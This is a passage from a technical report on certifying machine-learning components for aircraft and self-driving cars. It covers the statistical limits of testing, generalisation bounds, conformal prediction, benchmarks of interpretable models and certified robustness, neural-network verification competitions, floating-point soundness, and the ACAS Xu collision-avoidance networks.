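| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average wait for a single failure would be 1.1 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000. They noted that cost rarely allows more than ten test units.

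They also asked whether faster testing could help. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests at that speed would save no time, and someone must also determine whether each answer was right. A computer can run a frozen pedestrian detector on recorded images much faster than a car would meet them, so testing the detector is limited by the supply of independent encounters with reliable labels.

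Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement does not make the testing time practical either. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports diminishing returns in real test data. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of a command and control system, the mean time to failure grew by a factor of 3.6, while the total testing time grew by a factor of almost twelve. Returns diminish because frequent faults show up early and the remaining ones are rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error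 only once in 5,000 years of running.

The 10⁻⁹ requirement is less excessive than these figures suggest. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even if a system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Cars have an easier target, since human drivers kill people more often than aircraft systems do. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how much test driving would be needed. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. To estimate the fleet's actual death rate to within 20 per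 cent, they would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Driverless taxis have since covered more than 100 million miles, but they did so after regulators had allowed them into service.

Conventional flight software never had to pass such a test, so a developer could fairly ask why a neural network should. Littlewood and Strigini assumed that software should not be exempt where engineers otherwise quantify risk. Industrial standards give mixed guidance. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. The case for quantifying risk is stronger for learned components because some errors always remain after training, and an assessor needs to know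 how many.

### Error rates on a held-out test set

Most learned components make some mistakes even on a modest test, and then the zero-failure formula does not apply. The standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a sample can stray from the true average. If a developer sets aside $N$ examples that played no part in training, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured error rate $\hat R$ and the true one $R$ satisfy

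$$|R - \hat R| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For $N = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. A detector with a measured error rate of 2 per cent therefore has a true rate between 0.6 and 3.4 per cent. Halving the margin requires four times as many examples. The zero-failure bound shrinks much faster, in proportion to $1/N$, and 10,000 tests without an error would give a bound of 0.03 per cent.

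The formula does not include the number of weights, so it applies equally to a network with a billion weights and a small decision tree. It holds only if the developer does not use the test set to shape the model. A developer who fixes 1,000 models beforehand, compares them on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best widens the margin only to 2.3 points. A developer who looks at the errors, retrains and tests again on the same examples loses the guarantee.

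### Bounds from training data and model size

A generalisation bound tries to do without the held-out set. It limits the true error rate by the error rate on the training data plus a penalty for the model's complexity, because a flexible enough model can fit its training examples without learning anything general. One of the simplest versions counts the number of bits, $b$, needed to store the weights:

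$$R \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The braking-distance estimator has 369 weights, or 11,808 bits at 32 bits each. Suppose its developers count an error whenever the estimate is shorter than the actual stopping distance. With a million recorded stops, the penalty is 6.4 percentage points, which is loose but informative. For a detector with ten million weights and a million images, the penalty is more than 1,000 percentage points. An error bound above 100 per cent is called vacuous because it rules out no possible error rate.

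Researchers have found better penalties. The PAC-Bayes approach, as *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) explains, treats the network as a random draw from a distribution of networks. The penalty depends on how far training has moved this distribution from a starting one. Choosing the starting distribution well produced the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks, but they were far from tight. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained an error bound of about 16 per cent for a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, while its error rate on test data was about 3 per cent.

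These bounds matter to EASA because it asks applicants in its guidance to provide "quantifiable generalisation guarantees" and then check them against test data. It commissioned the MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) project to find out how applicants could comply. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran the project from 2022 to 2024. According to slides that EASA (2024) presented that July, the team tried 17 bounds on two kinds of network, first with a public set of clothing pictures and then on aviation tasks. Bounds calculated before training were vacuous for networks with far more weights than examples. Those calculated after training were tighter but still too high for deep networks. Some were tight for small networks with plenty of data.

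The executive summary of the *MLEAP Final Report*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, calls the results for deep networks "inconclusive". It also warns that some bounds based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who chose the network with the better bound could get the one that generalises worse. EASA has not adopted these conclusions as its own, but they imply that an applicant with a deep network cannot meet the objective by this means alone.

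This matters little to a certifier, because a held-out test usually gives a tighter limit on a finished model, whatever its size. Training-data bounds would be most useful for choosing an architecture before training, or when there are too few examples to hold some out for testing. On MLEAP's evidence, they can help in these cases if the network is small, which slightly favours choosing analysable models.

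### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction widens a model's answer until it is right often enough, without changing the model's own error rate. Suppose the developers of the braking estimator set aside 999 recorded stops and work out how far the real distance exceeded the estimate in each. They take the 990th smallest of these shortfalls, say 4 metres, and add it to every later estimate.

If the next stop comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls among the lowest 990 with a probability of 99 per cent, and the real distance exceeds the padded estimate in no more than 1 per cent of stops. In general, conformal prediction produces a set of answers $C(X)$ for an input $X$ such that the right answer $Y$ satisfies

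$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This holds for any model, although a bad one produces very large sets. For the pedestrian detector, the set might contain both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and the car would then have to slow down.

The argument needs exchangeability, meaning that every order of the recorded and future stops is equally probable. This assumption is slightly weaker than independence, but it fails if the car moves to a colder country or the tyres wear.

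Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over conditions. If nine stops in ten are on dry roads, the padded estimate could be long enough for every dry stop and too short for 10 per cent of wet stops, and the overall rate of underestimates would still be 1 per cent. The developers can calibrate wet and dry roads separately, but they then have to identify each condition in advance and collect data for it. They cannot keep dividing the conditions until every input has its own useful guarantee. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that, for continuous inputs, a method that assumes nothing about the distribution can achieve this only by giving uselessly wide answers.

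Conformal prediction also needs a very large sample to guarantee a very low failure rate. With $n$ calibration examples, the lowest rate it can guarantee without including every possible answer in its prediction set is $1/(n+1)$, so guaranteeing a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes about a billion examples.

### What the bounds assume

All these calculations require samples that are independent, or at least exchangeable, and that represent the conditions of use. They also require the model to stay the same after the test and every recorded answer to be correct.

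Camera frames are rarely independent. At 30 frames a second, 30,000 frames cover less than 17 minutes of driving, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next. The number of independent trials is therefore closer to the number of encounters than the number of frames. The MLEAP slides from EASA list broken independence between training, validation and test data among the weaknesses of common development practice.

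Representativeness is harder to ensure, because nobody has a complete list of driving conditions and how often each occurs. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* states that measuring it objectively would require knowing the exact distribution of what the component has to observe. It also states that developers must over-represent rare cases for a model to learn them, which means the data no longer match the frequencies in operation.

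The project's speech recogniser transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions. An Airbus model for this task performed excellently on Airbus recordings, which came from a few French airports, but poorly on recordings from other European sources. A confidence interval calculated from the French recordings would have been mathematically correct, but engineers could not have used it to predict the model's performance elsewhere in Europe. Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that engineers could not test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

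Rare conditions make the problem worse. If the detector misses everyone who carries a large umbrella, and such people account for one encounter in 100,000, a test of 30,000 encounters has a 74 per cent chance of including none of them. The detector rightly passes, because its error rate from this cause is only 10⁻⁵. If the carmaker then sells the car in a city where one pedestrian in a hundred carries such an umbrella, that rate rises a thousandfold, even though the model has not changed.

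Models rarely stay unchanged for long, because developers want to repair the faults they find. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nobody can say in advance how much harm it could do. Their remedy was to restart the count after a repair and run the program for a long time without a failure. Retraining makes this problem worse, because it usually changes most of the weights at once.

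Labelling errors also limit how low an error rate a test can establish. If annotators mislabel one image in a thousand, a test against their labels cannot establish an error rate of one in ten thousand, however many images it includes.

### Prior evidence

A tester who only counts failures ignores everything else known about the component. Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine the test results with earlier beliefs, but the conclusion depends on those beliefs. An assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, and then sees $t$ hours without a failure, should give the component a chance of $t/(t+s)$ of surviving another $s$ hours. For example, after a thousand hours without a failure, the component has only an even chance of surviving a thousand more.

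Stronger beliefs give better results, but few assessors can justify a complete probability distribution over failure rates. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues addressed this in 2011 with what became known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor commits to one modest statement, for example that the component has a probability $\theta$ of never failing at all. The method spreads the rest of the belief in the least favourable way, which here means placing it just above the target rate $p^*$, where it is both unacceptable and hardest to detect. After $n$ failure-free trials, the probability that the component meets its target is at least

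$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p^*)^n}$$

An assessor who wants to be 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and is already 90 per cent sure before testing, needs 750 million failure-free hours instead of 3 billion. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent needs 2.9 billion, and one who starts at 95 per cent needs no test. The method makes explicit that, at these levels, nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior belief.

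For conventional software, the belief that it never fails can rest on a simple design, careful review or a proof of correctness. Nobody can sensibly believe this of the pedestrian detector, so its assessor would have to argue for a tiny but positive failure rate, and no record of similar detectors supports one. An assessor can have a stronger basis for confidence in an analysable model. If engineers have proved that a braking estimator never goes below a trusted reference, the assessor has a reason for confidence before road testing, and the tests can add to it.

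### Simulation as statistical evidence

Simulation offers far more trials, and importance sampling makes them count for more by concentrating on dangerous situations. The tester draws situations $x$ from a distribution $g$ that favours danger, when their real distribution is $f$, and weights each failure to correct for this:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

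Suppose someone crosses in dense fog once in a million encounters, and a detector fails only then. The tester makes half of 10,000 simulated encounters foggy, so each foggy one has a weight of two in a million. If the detector fails in 50 of the foggy encounters, the estimated failure rate is 10⁻⁸ per encounter. Testing at natural frequencies would take about 100 million encounters to produce one failure.

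In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated road users to create dangerous situations for the car under test. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The mathematics guarantees only that the estimate approaches the failure rate in the simulated world. If dense fog actually occurs at one crossing in 10,000, the answer above is a hundred times too low. If the detector works better in simulated fog than in real fog, the answer is wrong by an unknown factor. A situation that $g$ never produces adds nothing to the estimate, even if it is deadly. To check the simulator where it matters most, engineers need real examples of the rare events, but they use simulation because those examples are scarce. The approach is more convincing for vehicle motion, which physics describes well,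 than for camera images.

### Statistical certificates and weaker targets

*Bounding the Black Box*, by Natan Levy and Gadi Perl, proposes to turn statistical testing into a formal certificate. A regulator sets a maximum acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer takes images that the detector classifies correctly and disturbs each one at random many times. For each disturbed image, a program records the highest score the detector gives to a wrong label. For each original image, the program fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates the probability of a score high enough to cause an error. The developer averages this probability over the images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The detector passes if the total is within the regulator's limit.

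The paper usefully separates the public decision about risk from its measurement. But it applies the method to emergency braking with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the method cannot show that the system meets this limit. Even if every average were zero, the Hoeffding margin would fall to 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence only after about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images. A computer that processed a billion images a second would need 73 years. The limit is also per hour, while the measured probability is per disturbed image, and the paper does not convert one into the other.

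The assumption of a normal distribution is another weak point. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the mean, and a test of fit on a practical number of samples can check only the middle of the distribution. The paper reports that the method came within 1 per cent of exact counts on small networks, which is far too coarse to support a claim of one in a billion. Because the procedure starts from images that the detector gets right, the calculation also leaves out any pedestrian the detector misses without a disturbance. The paper acknowledges that random sampling could overlook a narrow but catastrophic weakness. Its braking example contains no measurements.

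With a limit of one in a hundred, the same margin takes only about 23,000 images. Testing becomes practical when the system can tolerate more errors from the learned component, for instance because a monitor catches most of them. A designer who multiplies the two failure rates assumes that the component and the monitor fail independently. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could not justify this assumption for separately written versions of a program at very low failure rates, because observing the versions fail together would again take too long.

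## Benchmark experiments on analysable models and automatic verification

Developers who choose an analysable model need to know how much accuracy they lose, and those who keep an ordinary neural network and hope to prove something about it afterwards need to know which networks the tools can handle. Researchers measure both on benchmarks, which are shared sets of data or verification problems, because theory gives no figures for either.

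### Accuracy on tabular data

Tabular data fit in a spreadsheet, with one column for each measured quantity. The braking-distance estimator's four readings are an example. For data like these, a strong analysable candidate is the additive model, which fits a separate curve to each input and adds up the results. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each curve from many tiny decision trees, so the curve is a staircase that an engineer can plot and check step by step. If the staircase for speed never goes down, the estimate never falls as speed rises, whatever the other readings are. (Developers can also add terms for pairs of inputs, which they then have to check together.)

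In a purely additive model, one input cannot change the effect of another. By the textbook formula, a wet road adds 7.3 metres to the stopping distance from 10 metres per second and 29.1 metres from 20, but the model must add the same amount at both speeds. The least-squares fit to the four cases, wet and dry at each speed, is off by about 5.5 metres in each case, and it underestimates the distance for the fast, wet stop. An engineer can remove the error by having the model predict the logarithm of the distance, because logarithms turn the formula's multiplication into addition. The accuracy gap between types of model therefore depends partly on how well engineers prepare the data.

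On some real data the gap is too small to matter. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares models that predict heart disease from health-survey answers. An EBM scored 0.8430. Two popular versions of boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, scored 0.8439 and 0.8430. A neural network scored 0.8432, and TabICL, a large pretrained network for tables, scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 0.005, and the EBM was within that limit of every other model. It also made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed 19 minutes on a graphics processor, which would be a disadvantage in any device with a small computer.

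The interpretable network in *XNNTab* (2025) matches XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees, on two datasets and scores slightly below it on three others. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that its additive network performs about as well as opaque models, and that EBMs also perform well. Both papers test a method that they introduce, so the researchers had a strong incentive to tune it carefully. *XNNTab* also takes some of the competing models' scores from other papers, which used different training procedures.

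*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of interpretable models, found no overall favourite. It tested 16 methods on 216 real datasets, in more than 700,000 training runs. On the 137 datasets that required predicting a number, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, generally performed best, so a single decision tree, the easiest model to prove things about, was seldom the best choice. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no answer, no method was consistently better, and measurable features of the data, such as its size, did not help predict which method would do best. A developer with a yes-or-no task would have to try several. Methods that force a model to be small also took much longer to train, though the extra training costs little compared with certification.

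Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models only with each other, and the opaque models they compete with keep improving. In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues reported that tree ensembles beat neural networks on typical tables. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 datasets, finds that the best neural networks now match or beat boosted trees. A model that only matches XGBoost may therefore be worse than the current best, although in the heart-disease study the EBM also kept up with two of the newest pretrained networks.

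All these scores are averages, so two models with the same score can fail on different people. Comparing the scores also does not show how either model behaves in the rare cases that matter most in a safety assessment. But if the averages are equal, the developer has no reason to prefer the opaque model on grounds of accuracy.

### Certified accuracy on images

For images, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under every change within a stated radius. As *LiST* (2026) explains, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's real robustness, since the network may also be robust where the proof fails. Attacking the network gives an upper bound, because the attack may miss a weakness.

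Certified training can raise certified accuracy by adding a verifier's bounds to the loss, so that training favours weights for which proofs succeed. It usually guards against small changes to all pixel values at once. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images of ten kinds of object, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reported in 2023 about 80 per cent ordinary accuracy and 63 per cent certified accuracy for changes of up to two brightness steps out of 255. For changes of up to eight steps, the figures fell to about 53 and 35 per cent.

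More recent progress has come from networks with a Lipschitz bound. Their radii are Euclidean distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to two billion weights. The table compares its results with those of two earlier designs, the Cayley network of 2021 and LiResNet of 2023. ImageNet contains much larger photographs of a thousand kinds of object.

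| Test set | Network | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley | 0.14 | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley, enlarged, with synthetic training images | 0.14 | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, with synthetic training images | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 0.14 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
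| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, much of the improvement comes from more data and larger networks, since they add 12 points to the 2021 method's ordinary accuracy. LipNeXt gets only two or three points fewer of these images right than ordinary networks of modest size, which reach about 95 per cent. However, its certified accuracy drops to 55.8 per cent at a radius of 0.42.

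The loss of accuracy is much larger on ImageNet. ResNet-50, an ordinary design from 2015 with about 25 million weights, classifies about 76 per cent of images correctly, 19 points more than LipNeXt, which has eighty times as many weights. Vision transformers, pretrained on a larger collection of photographs, had passed 88 per cent by 2020. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of this research, describes a narrowing gap between the robustness networks show in tests and the robustness their design guarantees. The table supports this, but the gap is still wide on large photographs.

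The Lipschitz limit alone does not cause this loss. Dividing all of a network's scores by the same number makes it less sensitive without changing which score is highest, so any network with finite sensitivity has an equally accurate version that respects the limit. But the division also shrinks the margins between scores, which reduces the certified radius. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) shows this trade-off on CIFAR-10. Its Lipschitz-bounded network, with fewer than three million weights, classified 91.5 per cent of images correctly when tuned for accuracy. Tuning the design for robustness gave a certified accuracy of 64.3 per cent but lowered ordinary accuracy to 74 per cent.

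A developer can also get certificates for an ordinary network by randomised smoothing. A program runs the network on thousands of noisy copies of an image and takes the most frequent answer. A statistical argument then gives a radius within which, with high probability, changes to the image won't alter that answer. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method with standard pretrained models to reach a certified accuracy of 71 per cent on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. LipNeXt reaches 41 per cent at less than a third of that radius. On large photographs, the practice route has therefore produced better certificates, provided an assessor accepts a small chance of error in each one and the system can run the network thousands of times per image.

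### What verifiers can solve

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in Lisbon, of a yearly competition in which developers compare their verification tools. The developers choose their tools' settings, and the organisers run every tool on rented cloud computers, using standard file formats for networks and properties.

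*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules and results of the previous edition. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can prove the property, produce a counterexample or stop without an answer. It earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. All the queries in one benchmark must fit into six hours, so time limits are short, such as 20 seconds for a small text classifier and eight minutes for a traffic-sign network. Seven tools completed the evaluation on 25 benchmarks. The main track consisted of the 16 benchmarks that at least half the entrants had voted for.

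The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with case splitting on a graphics processor. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the main track, or 95 per cent. It proved the property in only 1,493 of these and found counterexamples in the other 1,082. Excluding the 1,080 queries about the small text classifiers, it solved 92 per cent. All 124 queries it did not solve concerned image classifiers.

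Neural network verification has advanced a good deal since the first verification competition in 2020. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), eight teams entered that year, and only one attempted all three categories. The five benchmarks were based on aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The collision-avoidance queries originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

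Here is how the 2025 winner did on seven of the benchmarks, including three from outside the main track.

| Network's task | Weights | Inputs | Solved | Proofs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Filtering sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 433 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 | 39 |
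| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 100 |
| Classifying small photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 125 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 43 of 45 | 0 |
| Classifying large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 17 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner solved every query about VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but fewer than two-thirds of those about transformers with under 80,000. This is partly because queries differ in how much the input may vary, and some of the VGG-16 queries let only a single pixel change. The choice of images also contributes. For the transformers, the benchmark's designers left out images that a basic method could already verify and images that an attack could easily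 defeat. For CIFAR-100, they left out the easily verified ones. The success rates therefore don't estimate the share of images for which a developer could get a proof in practice.

The remaining-life benchmark is the closest to a certification project. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, supplied networks that take in several hundred sensor readings and estimate how long a part will last. Some properties require the estimate to stay stable, or to move in the right direction, when readings change near a recorded point. Others require the estimate to fall in an expected range when the readings fall in theirs. Six of the seven tools settled all 62 queries, and 23 of the answers were counterexamples, which show that the networks violate some of the requirements. A developer would learn this within six hours and would then have to retrain the networks or reconsider the requirements.

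Results were worse for traffic signs. The most accurate of these networks recognised 96 per cent of German signs in ordinary tests. The queries allowed every pixel value to change by between one and 15 brightness steps. The winning verifier found counterexamples in 43 of 45 cases and did not prove the property in any. A better verifier could not have proved it in those 43 cases, because the property was false.

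Some designers also simplified their networks to suit the tools. The transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The object-detection benchmark replaces most of a well-known detector with a much smaller network that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels.

Wrong answers are uncommon among the leading tools. The main-track winner gave none, CORA two, NeuralSAT five, and SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of proving anything, 55. But Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another, because the machines rounded differently. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, the errors rose to 17 for NeuralSAT, 20 for CORA and 437 for SobolBox. NNV went from none to 19, all on CIFAR-100, where it had come first under the exact rule. In another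 benchmark all 50 properties are false by design, yet CORA reported proofs of 18 and NeuralSAT of 12. An assessor would want a second program to check any proof accepted from these tools, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs in a checkable form.

### Proofs that fail on the deployed network

Rounding can also mean that a correct proof doesn't hold for the deployed network. Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with real numbers, whereas the deployed network keeps a limited number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0, because the computer rounds $2^{24} + 1$ down to $2^{24}$. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. Reordering the sum as $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1 in both.

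In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used sums like this as hidden switches in a network that reads handwritten digits. One version got 98.11 per cent of the test digits right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. Other versions respond to the order in which the machine adds numbers, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. On one graphics processor, a network's accuracy was 0.11 per cent when it received images one at a time and 98.11 per cent in batches of ten.

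They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. A verifier that covered every way of running the network would have refused to certify any of them. All ten configurations failed this test for the switch that responds to precision, and all ten failed it for the hardest of the three switches that respond to order. Six failed it for the intermediate one, and none for the easiest. (The hardest switch never went off in any of the eight environments that the researchers tried, although it could in principle.)

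These networks were sabotaged, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often rounding invalidates a proof about a network that nobody has tampered with. In such a network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only where the proof holds by a tiny margin. The disagreements at VNN-COMP show that such cases occur. Sabotage also matters for certification, because a developer may buy a trained network from a supplier and rely on the proof to show that it contains nothing harmful.

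Szász and colleagues point to a partial remedy. If the deployed network always uses the same number format and adds in the same order, a verifier that uses that format and order can bound the real output. This consistency should be easier to achieve on a dedicated flight computer than on a graphics processor that divides work unpredictably. Another approach is to verify the program that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on networks written as C code, after earlier attempts had produced mixed results.

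Rounding error can also undermine Lipschitz certificates, a problem examined in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). The formula for the certified radius assumes exact arithmetic, but Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Anyone who deployed the network in that format would have to show that rounding error is too small to invalidate the certificate.

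### Which components the evidence covers

The pedestrian detector will meet much larger disturbances than any in these benchmarks. Fog that halves the contrast moves every pixel value halfway towards the average. If values typically lie a quarter of the scale from the average, an ImageNet photograph as a whole moves by about 48, or some 340 times the radius of 0.14. One VNN-COMP benchmark is more realistic because it moves the camera, but in its example the camera moves only a hundredth of a millimetre. No radius covers a type of vehicle that the network has never seen, because an image of one is not a small change to any image in the test set.

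Benchmark designers also have to choose properties they can express as numerical limits, so they never write a query for a pedestrian detector's most important requirement.

Within these limits, choosing an analysable model works for components that take in a modest number of meaningful measurements. An additive model often loses little or no accuracy, and an engineer can check each of its curves over the whole operating range. A developer who prefers an ordinary network can sometimes get an equally complete proof if there are only a few inputs. For example, the VNN-COMP winner resolved all 12 queries about the entire operating range of control networks with two to six inputs, proving six properties and finding counterexamples to the other six. With hundreds of inputs, most of the properties that tools have proved apply only near particular recorded points. A developer who needs a guarantee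 everywhere then has to choose a model whose structure provides it, such as a monotone network.

For images, this approach works only where imperceptible changes are themselves the hazard, for instance because an attacker might make them. Protecting against such changes lowers accuracy by a few points on images the size of CIFAR-10's and by about 19 points on full-size photographs. A pedestrian detector with a loss similar to the latter would probably miss more people in ordinary conditions than the guarantee could save.

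## Aircraft collision avoidance, where a complete specification exists

For most learned components, nobody can write down the right output for every input. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, is a well-studied exception. Its engineers calculated the best advice for a large grid of situations and stored the results in a table before anyone trained a network. An assessor can therefore check a network's output against each entry in the table.

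### From a table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which is meant to replace the collision avoidance system that airliners carry today. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) covers introducing the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in European airspace. ACAS Xu takes seven inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Once a second it issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no action, and the other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

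Engineers fill the table by dynamic programming. They give a collision a large cost and a turn a small one, and estimate how likely each situation $s$ is to lead to each next situation $s'$ under advisory $a$. The expected total cost is then

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $c$ is the immediate cost and the sum averages over what may happen next, assuming that the system goes on choosing the cheapest advisory. The table holds $Q$ for every situation and advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest value. To take invented figures, if a collision costs 10,000 and a turn costs 10, the system turns when this lowers the chance of a collision by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The advice is the best on average for one model of how aircraft behave, which does not guarantee that every encounter ends safely.

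The lookup tables can exceed the memory of a current flight management computer, which may have only 512 megabytes. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, work with five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each covers nearly 90 million situations and takes up 944 megabytes, for a total of 4.7 gigabytes. (Earlier papers give 2 gigabytes for a prototype.)

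Kyle Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table's scores, with one network for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 units, which gives it 13,305 weights. At four bytes per weight, the whole set takes 2.4 megabytes, the same total that *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) reports. Delseny and colleagues describe networks of "8 layers of 300 nodes each", but 300 is the number of hidden units in a whole network. Forty-five networks of the size they describe would need about 114 megabytes, but they give the size of the set as 3 megabytes.

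### Proofs about single advisories

Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for these networks and used Reluplex, their verifier, to search for inputs that violated a requirement. One requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied. Another requires the network to repeat a weak left turn advisory or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict if vertical separation is large. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and disagreed with the table. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

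Six of the ten requirements held wherever Reluplex tested them, but four of them applied to only one network each. A seventh held on 41 networks and timed out on four. An eighth timed out on the only network tested. The remaining two failed, one on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers judged those 35 failures acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. One successful proof took 50 hours for a single network.

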